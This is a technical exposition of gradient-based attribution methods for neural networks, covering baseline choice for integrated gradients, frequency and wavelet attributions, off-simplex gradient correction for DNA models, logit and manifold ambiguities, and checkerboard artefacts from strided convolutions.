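IG gives a feature that equals its baseline a score of zero, because a feature that doesn't differ between the input and the baseline can't account for the difference in their outputs. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this is useful for explaining a refused loan. If the baseline is an applicant of the same age, age scores zero and the attribution goes to features the refused applicant could change.

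Zero attribution is misleading when the baseline value is itself informative, as with the black ball on a white background. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal but gets no importance with an all-zero baseline. The paper also compares several baselines for images, each reflecting a different idea of what it means for information to be missing.

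| Baseline | What "missing" means | Consequence for the map |
|---|---|---|
| Black, or another single colour | Every pixel has that colour | Parts of the object in that colour score zero |
| Mean of the dataset | Every feature has its average value | Average values score zero |
| Maximum distance | Every pixel takes the extreme value furthest from its own | No pixel is blank by construction, but the baseline is a crude negative of the image |
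| Blurred copy | Fine detail is gone | Edges and textures get more credit than smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Every value is equally likely, whatever the neighbouring pixels are | One draw leaves random gaps where noise and image happen to agree |
| Gaussian noise around the image | Each pixel is uncertain by a chosen amount | The amount of noise decides how far away the comparison is |
| Training examples | Features take the values they have in other data | The map needs many samples to settle |

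For the last three, averaging over many baselines fills the random gaps. The result, which goes by the name of expected gradients, is

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · g_i(x′ + α(x − x′))]

where E is the average over baselines x′ and over positions α between 0 and 1. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

For a linear model, averaging over baselines only changes which feature value scores zero, although Sturmfels and colleagues present it as a way to avoid blindness to the baseline colour. The score becomes w_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the feature's average over the baselines, so a feature at that average still scores zero. Averaging does help when the model responds to departures in both directions. Suppose the risk is f(x) = (x − ½)², so that low and high values are both dangerous, and a patient has x = ½. A single baseline of ½ gives a score of 0. Baselines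 spread evenly from 0 to 1 give 0 − 1/12 ≈ −0.08, which correctly shows that the normal value lowers the risk.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines but did not name a best one. They took 1,000 photographs that the network Inception V4 classified correctly, removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how fast the class score fell. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring them, but that result is somewhat circular, because the test may favour a baseline that represents missing information in the same way. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

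There may be no single correct baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients (IG) gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. Each map is correct for its own baseline, so Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the baseline along with the map. They also raise a problem that reporting the baseline cannot solve. The path from a baseline such as an all-black image may run through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where training has not constrained the slopes that IG averages.

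### A baseline that the model has learned

One answer is to train the model on the baseline. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs. A diffusion language model learns to restore text in which a mask token has replaced some of the words, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. Steerling was trained with a random share of each block of text masked, from none to all of it, so its training text included sentences with almost any combination of words missing.

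To explain an output, Madsen and colleagues apply IG to the token embeddings, with the embedding of the mask token as the baseline. A token's score is the inner product of its distance from the mask with the average gradient along the path. They argue that the mask has become a learned representation of "no information at this position". Models that predict the next token have no equivalent, since nothing in their training teaches them to read a zero vector or a padding token as a missing word. (Zero vectors cause a further problem in networks with normalisation layers.)

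The advantage of a mask baseline is clearest when we move one token from the mask to its actual value and keep the others fixed. By completeness, the token's score then equals the drop in the output when the mask replaces it. The model was trained on both kinds of text, so the drop reflects its behaviour on inputs it learned to handle. If all the tokens move together, their scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual prompt and a fully masked one.

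Madsen and colleagues go further and say the model was trained on states along the whole path, which seems too strong. In training, each position held either the mask or a real token, never an embedding between the two. The interior of the path may therefore be out of distribution, even though its ends are not. When all tokens move together, the gradients in the interior determine how the total is divided among the tokens. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern a separate part of the model that represents concepts, so they don't show how well the token scores predict the effect of masking.

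The mask also represents an unknown word at that position, which differs from deleting the word and closing the gap. A score relative to the mask therefore measures how much the word's identity contributed, given that some word was there.

### The same signal in time and in frequency

The re-encodings so far have changed each feature's numbers separately, but a more drastic kind mixes the features. For example, a sound recording is a list of air-pressure values over time, but we can also describe it as a sum of waves of different frequencies and list the strength of each wave. The Fourier transform converts the first list into the second, and its inverse converts it back without loss.

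Let z be the list of strengths and let B be the matrix of the inverse transform, so that x = Bz and column k of B is the wave with frequency k. (Fourier strengths are complex numbers, but we can treat the real and imaginary parts as two features and add their scores.) The chain rule gives

∂f/∂z_k = Σ_n B_nk · g_n(x)

The gradient for a frequency's coefficient z_k is thus the dot product of the time gradient and that frequency's wave. Multiplying by z_k and summing over all frequencies gives Σ_n x_n·g_n(x), the total of Gradient × Input in time. The totals also match for IG, because the transform is linear. A straight path in time is therefore also straight in frequency, and IG evaluates the model on exactly the same signals.

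A signal with two samples, such as (5, 3), is enough to see what changes. We can also describe this signal by its mean, 4, and half the difference between its samples, 1.

| Gradient × Input for | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Mean | Half-difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ − x₂ | 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| f = x₁ | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The first model responds only to change, which is easy to see from the mean and half-difference. The second depends on the input at a single moment, which is clear in the time coordinates but obscure in the mean and half-difference. Both descriptions in each row are right because they divide the same total among different parts, just as a household's yearly spending can be broken down by month or by category.

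Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, turn this into a practical tool. They place the inverse transform in front of a trained network as an extra layer, so the network accepts frequencies without retraining. Any attribution method can then score the frequencies. They mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which only requires passing the existing time scores back through one more layer. *XAI-based Comparison* (2023) applies the same method to audio event classification.

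One of their networks classified the sex of speakers from raw recordings of spoken digits with 92% accuracy. The scores over time were spread fairly evenly across the loud part of the recording, which reveals little. The highest scores over frequency lay at 99–156 Hz and in two narrow bands above that for male speakers, and at 182–255 Hz and 392–487 Hz for female speakers. The lower bands match the typical pitch of male voices (85–155 Hz) and female voices (165–255 Hz), and the higher bands match their overtones. The time map was correct, since the network does use samples from the whole word, but it has no score for pitch, which is a pattern across many samples.

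The frequency map also exposed a shortcut. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a digit classifier on recordings in which they had added noise only to the zeros. It labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the speaker had said. The frequency scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was, whereas the time-domain map showed only that the silence before and after the word had become relevant.

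Their last example is less convincing. For a network that classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms, the highest score fell on frequency zero in 44.3% of cases. Frequency zero represents the mean of the trace, which cardiologists do not use, so Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a shortcut. But adding a constant to every sample of a trace changes only the coefficient at frequency zero. If we also adjust the biases to compensate, the network's behaviour stays the same, while Gradient × Input changes only at frequency zero. Kindermans and colleagues found that LRP also depends on such offsets. The high score may therefore reflect the choice of zero point for the traces. A direct test of the conclusion would be to add a constant to the traces without adjusting the biases and check whether the predicted classes change.

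### When a clean frequency map is uninformative

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend IG to any invertible, differentiable transform, including complex-valued ones. They illustrate it with a small hand-built network that separates slow waves (around 1 Hz) from fast ones (around 4 Hz). The network has two channels, one with a filter that passes low frequencies and one with a filter that passes high frequencies. Each channel then sets negative values to zero and averages the result. For a pure sine wave of amplitude A, a channel's output is A·b/π, where b is the filter's gain at that frequency.

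If we assume that the fast channel's filter has the same gain b for all high frequencies and causes no delay, we can work out the channel's time map. The slope at a sample is b/2N if the sample is positive and −b/2N if it is negative, where N is the number of samples. Multiplying by the sample gives b·|x_n|/2N. The time map has the shape of the wave with its troughs flipped upwards, and the scores add up to A·b/π, as they should. In frequency, the entire score falls on 4 Hz.

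The peak in the frequency map would appear for any model, so its agreement with this network's design doesn't show that the map is a better explanation. A pure wave has only one non-zero frequency, so with a zero baseline every other frequency scores zero, and completeness assigns the whole output to the one that remains. A network that only returned the tenth sample would also produce a single peak at 4 Hz. The peak's height does depend on the network, since it includes the gain b.

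Real signals contain many frequencies at once, so their maps can be more informative. Kechris and colleagues explained a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. In one recording, the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, and the scores peaked at the true heart rate and at twice that frequency. In another, where the error was 26.78 beats per minute, they peaked at frequencies from interference such as arm movement.

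Kechris and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring 3% of features. Deleting frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, and deleting time points changed it by 10.13. The comparison would favour frequencies even if the two maps were equally good, because a pulse is nearly periodic. A few frequencies hold most of the signal, while 3% of the time points hold only a small part.

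A second test avoids this problem by using only one set of coordinates. Researchers testing a network that detects epileptic seizures in brain recordings split the recording into statistically independent sources and deleted one. Deleting the highest-scoring source changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.177, compared with 0.0083 for a random source.

Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen transform can produce clean but misleading maps. A plain Fourier transform suits steady rhythms but spreads a brief click over all frequencies. Wavelets, which are short bursts of oscillation, are a compromise. A wavelet transform describes a signal by how strongly bursts of different widths occur at different places. The mean and half-difference of two samples are, up to scaling, the simplest example. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) computes gradients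 and IG for wavelet strengths in audio, images and three-dimensional volumes. For a photograph of an elephant, its map locates the evidence at the trunk and ears and, unlike a pixel map, also separates it into fine skin texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges.

Comparisons of plain gradients across those scales again depend on the choice of units. Kasmi and colleagues give every wavelet the same total energy, whatever its width. Another common convention gives every wavelet the same total absolute value. Switching to it would leave IG scores unchanged, but for images it changes the ratio of plain gradients at adjacent scales by a factor of two, or 32 over five steps. A gradient map could therefore shift its emphasis from coarse shapes to fine texture with no change in the model.

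## Gradients in directions the data never vary

Some encodings can represent inputs that cannot exist, and a gradient also has components in directions that lead to those inputs. One-hot DNA is the clearest case. It encodes each letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest, so A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The four numbers always sum to 1, so real sequences never vary in the direction that raises all four equally.

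We can add the term c(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) at one position to any model f. The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so the new model makes exactly the same predictions as f on real DNA, whatever the value of c. But each of the four derivatives at that position rises by c. If c is large enough, a saliency map will show this position as the most important in the sequence.

### Subtracting the mean slope

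Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component. Sets of four non-negative numbers that sum to 1 form a simplex, a solid with one letter at each corner. The vector n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) has length 1 and is perpendicular to the simplex. If G is the gradient at one position, its component along n is G·n, and taking that component away leaves

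G − (G·n)n = G − μ(1, 1, 1, 1), where μ = ¼(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)

The correction subtracts the mean of the four slopes from each one. The extra term adds c to every slope and therefore to the mean, so the subtraction removes it. For proteins, the correction uses the mean of 20 slopes, one for each amino acid.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 2, 2, 1). The mean is 2, so the corrected gradient is (1, 0, 0, −1).

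| | A | C | G | T | Estimated effect of changing A to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of f | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Gradient after adding the term with c = 10 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 11 | −2 |
| Either gradient, corrected | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The removed part, (2, 2, 2, 2), has length 4, and the whole gradient has length √18 ≈ 4.24. The angle between the gradient and the simplex is therefore arcsin(4/4.24), or about 71°, so most of the gradient pointed in a direction in which sequences can't vary. The correction preserves the differences between the letters' gradient values, and only these differences affect the estimated result of a mutation.

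If the sequence has an A at this position, its Gradient × Input score falls from 3 to 1. The corrected score is the slope for A minus the average slope, which estimates the advantage of A over a randomly chosen letter. For a linear model, this equals the IG score with the baseline (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), summed over the four entries. The uncorrected score corresponds to a baseline of (0, 0, 0, 0), which represents a position with no letter and lies off the simplex. IG has the same problem with an all-zero baseline, because the extra term adds c to the observed letter's score. With a real sequence as the baseline, the term adds c to the observed letter and subtracts c from the baseline's letter, so it cancels in the position's total.

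We have to subtract the mean before multiplying by the input. If we multiply first, the map at this position is (3, 0, 0, 0), and subtracting the mean gives (2.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75). With c = 10, the first entry would be 9.75, so the arbitrary term still affects the result.

Biologists also use in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and runs the model again. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that this needs no correction, because it evaluates the model only on real sequences, where the extra term is zero. It takes more computation than a gradient, since a sequence of 200 letters has 600 single-letter mutants to run, while one backward pass gives the whole gradient.

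### How much the correction helps

Majdandzic and colleagues measured the benefit on synthetic data, for which they knew the right answer. They planted motifs, short patterns to which particular proteins bind, in 20,000 sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a small core set, while negative sequences contained motifs drawn from a pool of the core set and 100 others. They trained four convolutional networks, each from 50 random initialisations, and compared saliency maps, IG and two averaged-gradient methods with the planted motifs. The correction consistently improved the maps on three measures of similarity.

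Of the three measures, cosine similarity was almost bound to improve. The true map was the matrix of letter probabilities minus ¼, so its four entries at each position sum to zero and it lies parallel to the simplex. Removing the gradient's component perpendicular to the simplex leaves its inner product with this map unchanged and shortens the gradient, which raises any positive cosine similarity. The other two measures are real tests because they depend on how well a single score per position separates motifs from background.

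The gain depends on the angle α between the gradient and the simplex. *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), an earlier workshop paper, shows that the correction can raise the cosine similarity at a position by at most 1 − cos α, which is 0.5 at 60° but only 0.09 at 25°. Majdandzic and Koo called the overall improvement modest but very consistent, while the 2023 paper calls it substantial.

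Even a random gradient tends to have a small angle to the simplex, because three of the four dimensions lie in it. This weakens both papers' interpretation of small angles, which they treat as the normal case and as a sign that networks learn functions roughly aligned with the simplex. For random directions in four dimensions, the density of the angle is (2/π)cos²α, which gives the last column below.

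| Angle larger than | Share of positions in the trained network's maps | Share for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | about 20–40% | 39% |
| 45° | about 10–20% | 18% |
| 60° | about 5–15% | 6% |

Majdandzic and Koo report that the angles at motif positions had a standard deviation of around 25°. Random directions would give 33°, so the networks' gradients are only somewhat better aligned than chance at motifs. The spread was wider at background positions, which fits the false peaks that biologists often see in these maps.

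Majdandzic and colleagues found similar angles in networks trained on ten ChIP-seq datasets, which record where proteins bind to the genome. The true map is unknown for these data, so they used the average saliency map of 50 slightly different networks in its place. The correction again helped more at positions with larger angles. They also show corrected maps for models of enhancer activity (STARR-seq) and of DNA accessibility in different cells (DNase-seq and ATAC-seq). For the published models of enhancer activity and DNase-seq accessibility, they chose the displayed sequences for their large angles and convincing corrections, so these examples show the method at its best. The correction can make little difference even at a large angle, often because the scores there were small to begin with.

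### Why training leaves the slopes alone

Majdandzic and colleagues observed that networks with larger random initial weights ended up with larger off-simplex gradients. This happens for the same reason that a feature that is always 0 in training keeps its initial weight. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights only by multiples of training inputs, so a component perpendicular to every training input never changes.

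One-hot sequences have many such components. Let the direction v have the value c_l in all four entries at position l. A sequence of L letters has a single 1 at each position, so its inner product with v is c₁ + … + c_L. If the c's sum to zero, this is zero for every sequence, which gives L − 1 independent directions in which changing the weights has no effect. In the remaining direction, where all the c's are equal, changing the weights has the same effect as changing the bias. Training does move the weights in that direction, but the data cannot determine how to split the effect between weights and bias.

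Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turn this argument into bounds. Suppose the data lie in a subspace of a d-dimensional input space, with ℓ free directions perpendicular to it. The network has m neurons, of which k are active for the input in question, and gradient descent trains only the first layer. With standard initial weights, the length of the gradient's off-data part almost certainly lies between

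√(kℓ / 2md) and √(2kℓ / md)

however long the training lasts. For DNA sequences of 200 letters, d = 800 and ℓ = 199. If half the neurons are active, the length is between 0.25 and 0.50. Dividing the initial weights by ten divides both bounds by ten.

Weight decay, applied as a penalty on large weights, also helps because it multiplies the free components by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. The genomic networks had such a penalty, but it was far too weak. With plain gradient descent and their settings (λ of one in a million, η of at most 0.001 and 14,000 steps), the free components would shrink by less than 0.01%. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), high weight decay removed the off-data error faster but left a larger error on the regression task.

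The bounds do not carry over exactly to the genomic networks, which share weights between positions and were trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately. This rescaling can move the weights along a free direction, but the data still do not determine their final position along it.

### Letters that never occur at a position

Subtracting the mean works when all four letters occur at a position. Khodagholi and Yousefi describe the case where some letters never occur there. Suppose every training sequence has a G at a given position, and the model contains a term θx_A there. The term is zero on all the training data, so θ can have any value. Its gradient is (θ, 0, 0, 0), and subtracting the mean gives θ(¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). The arbitrary θ remains because replacing G with A moves the input along the simplex, from one corner to another.

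In this situation the correction can make a map worse. Before the correction, the observed G had a Gradient × Input score of 0, and the arbitrary slope affected only an absent letter. Afterwards, G's score is −θ/4.

The problem occurs in real data. Khodagholi and Yousefi examined a dataset of 30,483 RNA sequences, each nine letters long, from an experiment on how cells splice the gene BRCA2. All of them have G at the fourth position and either C or U at the fifth, so three columns of the encoding are always zero at the fourth position and two at the fifth. If the first layer connects every input to h neurons, 5h weights receive no information from the data. Software that looked for T, which DNA has in place of U, would count 13 empty columns instead of five.

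The same geometry suggests a stricter correction, which averages only over the letters that occur at a position and leaves the others blank. Suppose the gradient at the fifth position, where only C and U occur, were 3 for A, 2 for C, 2 for G and 1 for U. The mean for C and U would be 1.5, so their corrected slopes would be 0.5 and −0.5. At the fourth position, where only G occurs, G would get 0 and the map would contain no information about alternatives, because these data can't support any.

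In silico mutagenesis does not solve this problem. A sequence with A in place of G is a valid input, so the model returns a prediction, but θ determines that prediction. A convolutional network may do better because it applies the same weights at many positions and can learn about A from other positions. Khodagholi and Yousefi note that this requires a separate analysis of all the positions a filter covers.

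### A term shared by all classes

A classifier's logit gradients can also change without affecting its predictions. Softmax computes the probability of class i as p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j), where the f's are the logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single logit can have any structure without a change in how the network classifies.

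Suppose a classifier of three-pixel images has the logits 2x₁ for "dog" and x₂ for "cat". The gradient of the dog logit is (2, 0, 0). If we add 10x₃ to both logits, it becomes (2, 0, 10), and the third pixel dominates the map although the probabilities do not depend on it. Subtracting the mean fixes this, as it does for DNA, but here the mean is taken over classes. The dog logit minus the average logit is x₁ − ½x₂, with or without the extra term, and its gradient is (1, −½, 0). This gradient also shows the effect of the second pixel, which is evidence for "cat" and was missing from the original map.

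Unlike the off-simplex component, g can vary along directions in which the data vary, so restricting a gradient to those directions would not remove it.

Training does put some limit on g. The derivatives of the usual classification loss with respect to the logits are p_j minus 1 for the correct class and p_j for the others, so they sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the sum of the last layer's weight vectors over all classes therefore keeps its initial random value. The average of 100 random weight vectors is about a tenth as long as one of them, so in a network with many classes the shared term may well be small. Comparing a logit's map before and after subtracting the average logit tests this and takes little compute.

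Srinivas and Fleuret also consider the gradient of the loss, which g does not affect, but this gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident, and small random influences from training can then dominate it. Losses with nearly equal values can also have very different gradients. For example, adding a ripple ε·sin(mx) to the loss, with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

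Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit gradients, although they can be arbitrary, usually look sensible because a classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. We can read a logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant, and its gradient then points towards more typical images of the class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks with penalties that made the implicit density fit the data better or worse. Gradient maps became cleaner when the fit improved and noisier when it worsened. Accuracy fell in both cases, from 78.0% to 72.2% with the better fit and to 74.9% with the worse one, so map quality did not follow accuracy.

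A further test used each network's gradients to choose the pixels least relevant to the ordinary network, replaced those pixels with the mean colour and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the networks with a better-fitting density identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Another network's gradients cannot represent the ordinary network's gradients more faithfully than its own do, so they probably did better because they followed the structure of the images. This suggests that success in such a test can depend on how well the gradients reflect the data.

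Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients entirely. This advice is broader than the softmax argument justifies, because subtracting the average logit (or a rival class's logit) already removes the ambiguity, though it does not reduce noise from other sources.

### Photographs and the data manifold

Nobody can write down the directions in which natural images vary. Moving or brightening an object in a photograph gives another realistic photograph, but changing one pixel at random gives an unrealistic one. Many researchers believe that natural images lie near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The directions along the surface at a given image form the tangent space there, which plays the role that the simplex plays for DNA.

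In two dimensions, suppose all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. A gradient of (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) along the line and (1, −1) perpendicular to it. Adding c(x₁ − x₂) to the model changes only the second part and none of the predictions on the data.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured this split for image classifiers in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, and used it to generate a new dataset of handwritten digits. These digits vary in exactly 10 dimensions of a 1,024-dimensional pixel space, and the tangent space can be computed from the autoencoder's derivatives. They then trained a classifier on the generated digits and divided the length of each map's tangent part by the length of the whole map.

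| Map | Fraction of length in the tangent space | Approximate share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient × Input | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

The gradient is much better aligned with the data than chance, yet about 90% of its squared length is still perpendicular to the manifold. The alignment was weaker on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For the gradients that Bordt and colleagues showed to participants in a user study, the average fraction of the gradient's length along the manifold was 0.27. Chance would give about 0.22, since the autoencoder used 144 dimensions for 3,072 pixel values.

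The tangent part of a digit's map shows strokes and gaps, such as negative scores where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. The perpendicular part looks like scattered spots. Participants chose the tangent part as the more structured in 580 of 600 trials and made no choice in the other 20. However, any vector in the tangent space is structured, so a method that returned a random one would produce structured maps that had nothing to do with the model, as Bordt and colleagues point out.

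IG, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) were better aligned than the plain gradient on all six datasets. Bordt and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that well-aligned maps explain more. But the input multiplier could also explain the better alignment of IG and Gradient × Input. If the data contain the same picture at different levels of contrast, the picture itself is a tangent direction, and multiplying any gradient by it could raise that gradient's alignment. When participants were asked which map better highlighted the object, they preferred Gradient × Input to the plain gradient by 217 votes to 36, and the multiplier could have influenced this choice too.

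A classifier can be accurate without its gradients aligning with the tangent space of the data. At the start of training, the gradients were no better aligned than random vectors. Their alignment improved quickly, then worsened as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier can have zero test error while its gradient lies in the tangent space for nearly half of all inputs and is perpendicular to it for nearly all the others.

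Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to maximise its error, prevented the late decline. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the connection in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Small random noise u changes the output by about g·u, where g is the gradient, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of g. If the noise points only off the manifold, the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the part of g perpendicular to the manifold. Having a gradient that lies along the manifold is therefore equivalent to largely ignoring small off-manifold noise.

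Srinivas and colleagues add that some directions along the manifold do not matter for the label. For example, the background of a cat photograph can vary realistically while the label stays the same. They argue that the gradients of the best possible classifier highlight only the parts of the image that carry information about the class. Suppressor variables are an exception, since a feature unrelated to the class can still help a model cancel noise in another feature. Srinivas and colleagues also had to assume a distribution of perturbed images to define the best possible classifier's gradients off the manifold, because the data define that classifier only on the manifold. Which off-manifold gradients count as correct therefore depends on the distribution chosen.

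### Training the same network again

If the data don't determine some slopes, networks that differ only in their random seed should have different gradient maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured this difference in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* by training 30 copies of each of several networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The ResNet18 copies were almost equally accurate (87.4% to 89.1%). For each photograph, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it. A ratio below 1 means a single network's map contains more variation than common signal.

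| Signal-to-noise ratio on Imagenette | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| IG | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SHAP estimates Shapley values, and Grad-CAM scores the coarse grid of a late layer instead of the pixels. For ResNet18, the variation in the gradient was about 70% larger than the signal. The ratios also slightly overstate the signal, because averaging 30 unrelated maps would still give a ratio of about 0.18. In some photographs the maps for the two networks shown highlighted quite different areas, although Woerl and colleagues chose these examples by hand.

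In smaller experiments on images of clothing, wider networks gave more stable gradients, while depth and non-linear operations made them less stable. Single-layer linear networks had by far the most stable gradients.

Frozen initial weights cannot be the only cause. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same initial weights and varied only the random choices made during training, such as the order of the images, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. Starting from the same weights also moves the average map towards whatever those weights favour. After allowing for this, we can estimate from the two ratios that the initial weights account for only about an eighth of the variance. This estimate is rough and comes from one architecture, but it suggests that most "initialisation noise" arises during training. It also does not show how much of the variation lies off the manifold, because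 later layers can combine the same frozen first-layer weights in different ways.

Averaging the maps of n networks divides the variation by √n. With 30 networks, the ratio for ResNet18 gradients rises by a factor of 5.5, to about 3. Averaging shrinks components whose sign depends on the seed, including off-simplex slopes and random terms shared by all logits. Woerl and colleagues warn that averaging does not remove the effects of the architecture, the training settings or the explanation method itself. For example, the input multiplier is the same for every network, so averaging does not reduce it.

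Averaging also changes what the map describes. The average of several networks' gradients is the gradient of their averaged logits, so the averaged map is faithful to an ensemble that averages its members' logits. Woerl and colleagues want to learn about the phenomenon behind the data, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's response to treatment. Differences between networks are a nuisance for that purpose, but they matter to someone checking one deployed network. Woerl and colleagues suspect that the variation arises partly because networks rely on different features of the same class, in which case averaging would hide which features each network uses.

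### Artefacts or facts about the function?

For one-hot DNA, the gradient component that points off the simplex correctly describes the function's slope, but the re-encoding test shows that it is an artefact of the encoding. Because x_T is always 1 − x_A − x_C − x_G, we can drop the fourth number and write each letter with three. This loses no information, and the model can be adjusted to give exactly the same outputs. The gradients (3, 2, 2, 1) and (13, 12, 12, 11) then both become (2, 1, 1), the slopes for A, C and G relative to T. The re-encoding removes the off-simplex component without changing what the model can do.

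The slope for a letter missing from the training data does not vanish in this way. If someone fed the model a sequence with that letter, the slope would roughly describe what the model predicts. In Khodagholi and Yousefi's terms, the map is faithful to the model, but training does not support the dependence it shows.

For images, gradients off the data manifold can describe real model behaviour, because pixel values there are valid inputs and networks respond to them. Melamed and colleagues prove that, if the directions in which the data never vary greatly outnumber the neurons, moving along a single direction perpendicular to all the data can reverse the classification of any data point, usually with a small step. A gradient map that left out this direction would hide a real weakness. The off-manifold gradient is therefore among the most important things to know when assessing a classifier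 that accepts files from strangers.

Bordt and colleagues take the opposite view, that a component with no meaningful relation to the data is not an explanation, even if the model is highly sensitive to it. Another result from Melamed and colleagues supports this view for ordinary inputs. When they reduced the initial weights of a network's first layer, attacks perpendicular to the data needed much larger steps, while attacks along the data needed steps of about the same size as before. The off-data slopes can thus change a great deal while the network's sensitivity along the data hardly changes. A doctor would learn little from the off-data slopes about why a network classified an unaltered X-ray as pneumonia.

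The disagreement is therefore mostly about which inputs the explanation should cover. If the model will receive only images like those in its training data, the tangent part of the gradient is what matters, though its accuracy depends on the autoencoder used to define it. The explanation should also include the rest of the gradient if the model may receive noisy or manipulated images.

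## Convolution strides, pooling and image patches

Most image networks shrink the image as they process it, either by sampling it at regular intervals or by cutting it into square patches. Both methods use a regular grid, which leaves a pattern in the gradient that stays in the same place in the image even when the object in the photograph moves.

### A checkerboard from one layer

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each stop. The stride is the distance between stops. With a stride of 2, the kernel skips every other position, which halves the height and width of the result.

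Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example. Every pixel in a 16×16 image has the value 1. A 2×2 kernel has the weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. It moves across the image with a stride of 2, so the blocks it covers don't overlap. The model's output is the sum of the kernel's results over all 64 blocks. The gradient is therefore −1 at the bottom-right pixel of every block and 1 at the other three. One pixel in four stands out in the gradient map, even though the image is uniform. The model is linear, so the map would be the same for any other image.

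The stride causes the pattern. With a stride of 1, each of the four weights would multiply every pixel away from the border once, so the gradient at each of these pixels would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

When a kernel is wider than its stride, its successive positions overlap. If a one-dimensional kernel has the weights (a, b, c) and a stride of 2, the gradient alternates between b and a + c. With equal weights, every other pixel gets twice as much gradient as its neighbours. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) points out that in two dimensions the two patterns multiply, so some pixels get four times as much as others. The article is mainly about networks that generate images. These networks often enlarge images with the same operation that backpropagation applies to a strided convolution, and the generated images show the same checkerboard pattern.

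The gradient in the one-dimensional case is flat only if b = a + c, as with the weights (1, 2, 1), and ordinary training does not enforce this balance. Deep networks also have several strided layers. A layer that works on an image already shrunk by a factor of four leaves a pattern that repeats every eight pixels of the original, so a single map can contain several overlapping grids.

The extreme case is a 1×1 kernel with a stride of 2. It uses only one position in every four, so the other three get no gradient through that layer. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) notes that ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used image classifiers, both contain such layers. These layers are on shortcuts that run alongside larger convolutions, so the skipped positions still get gradient through those convolutions.

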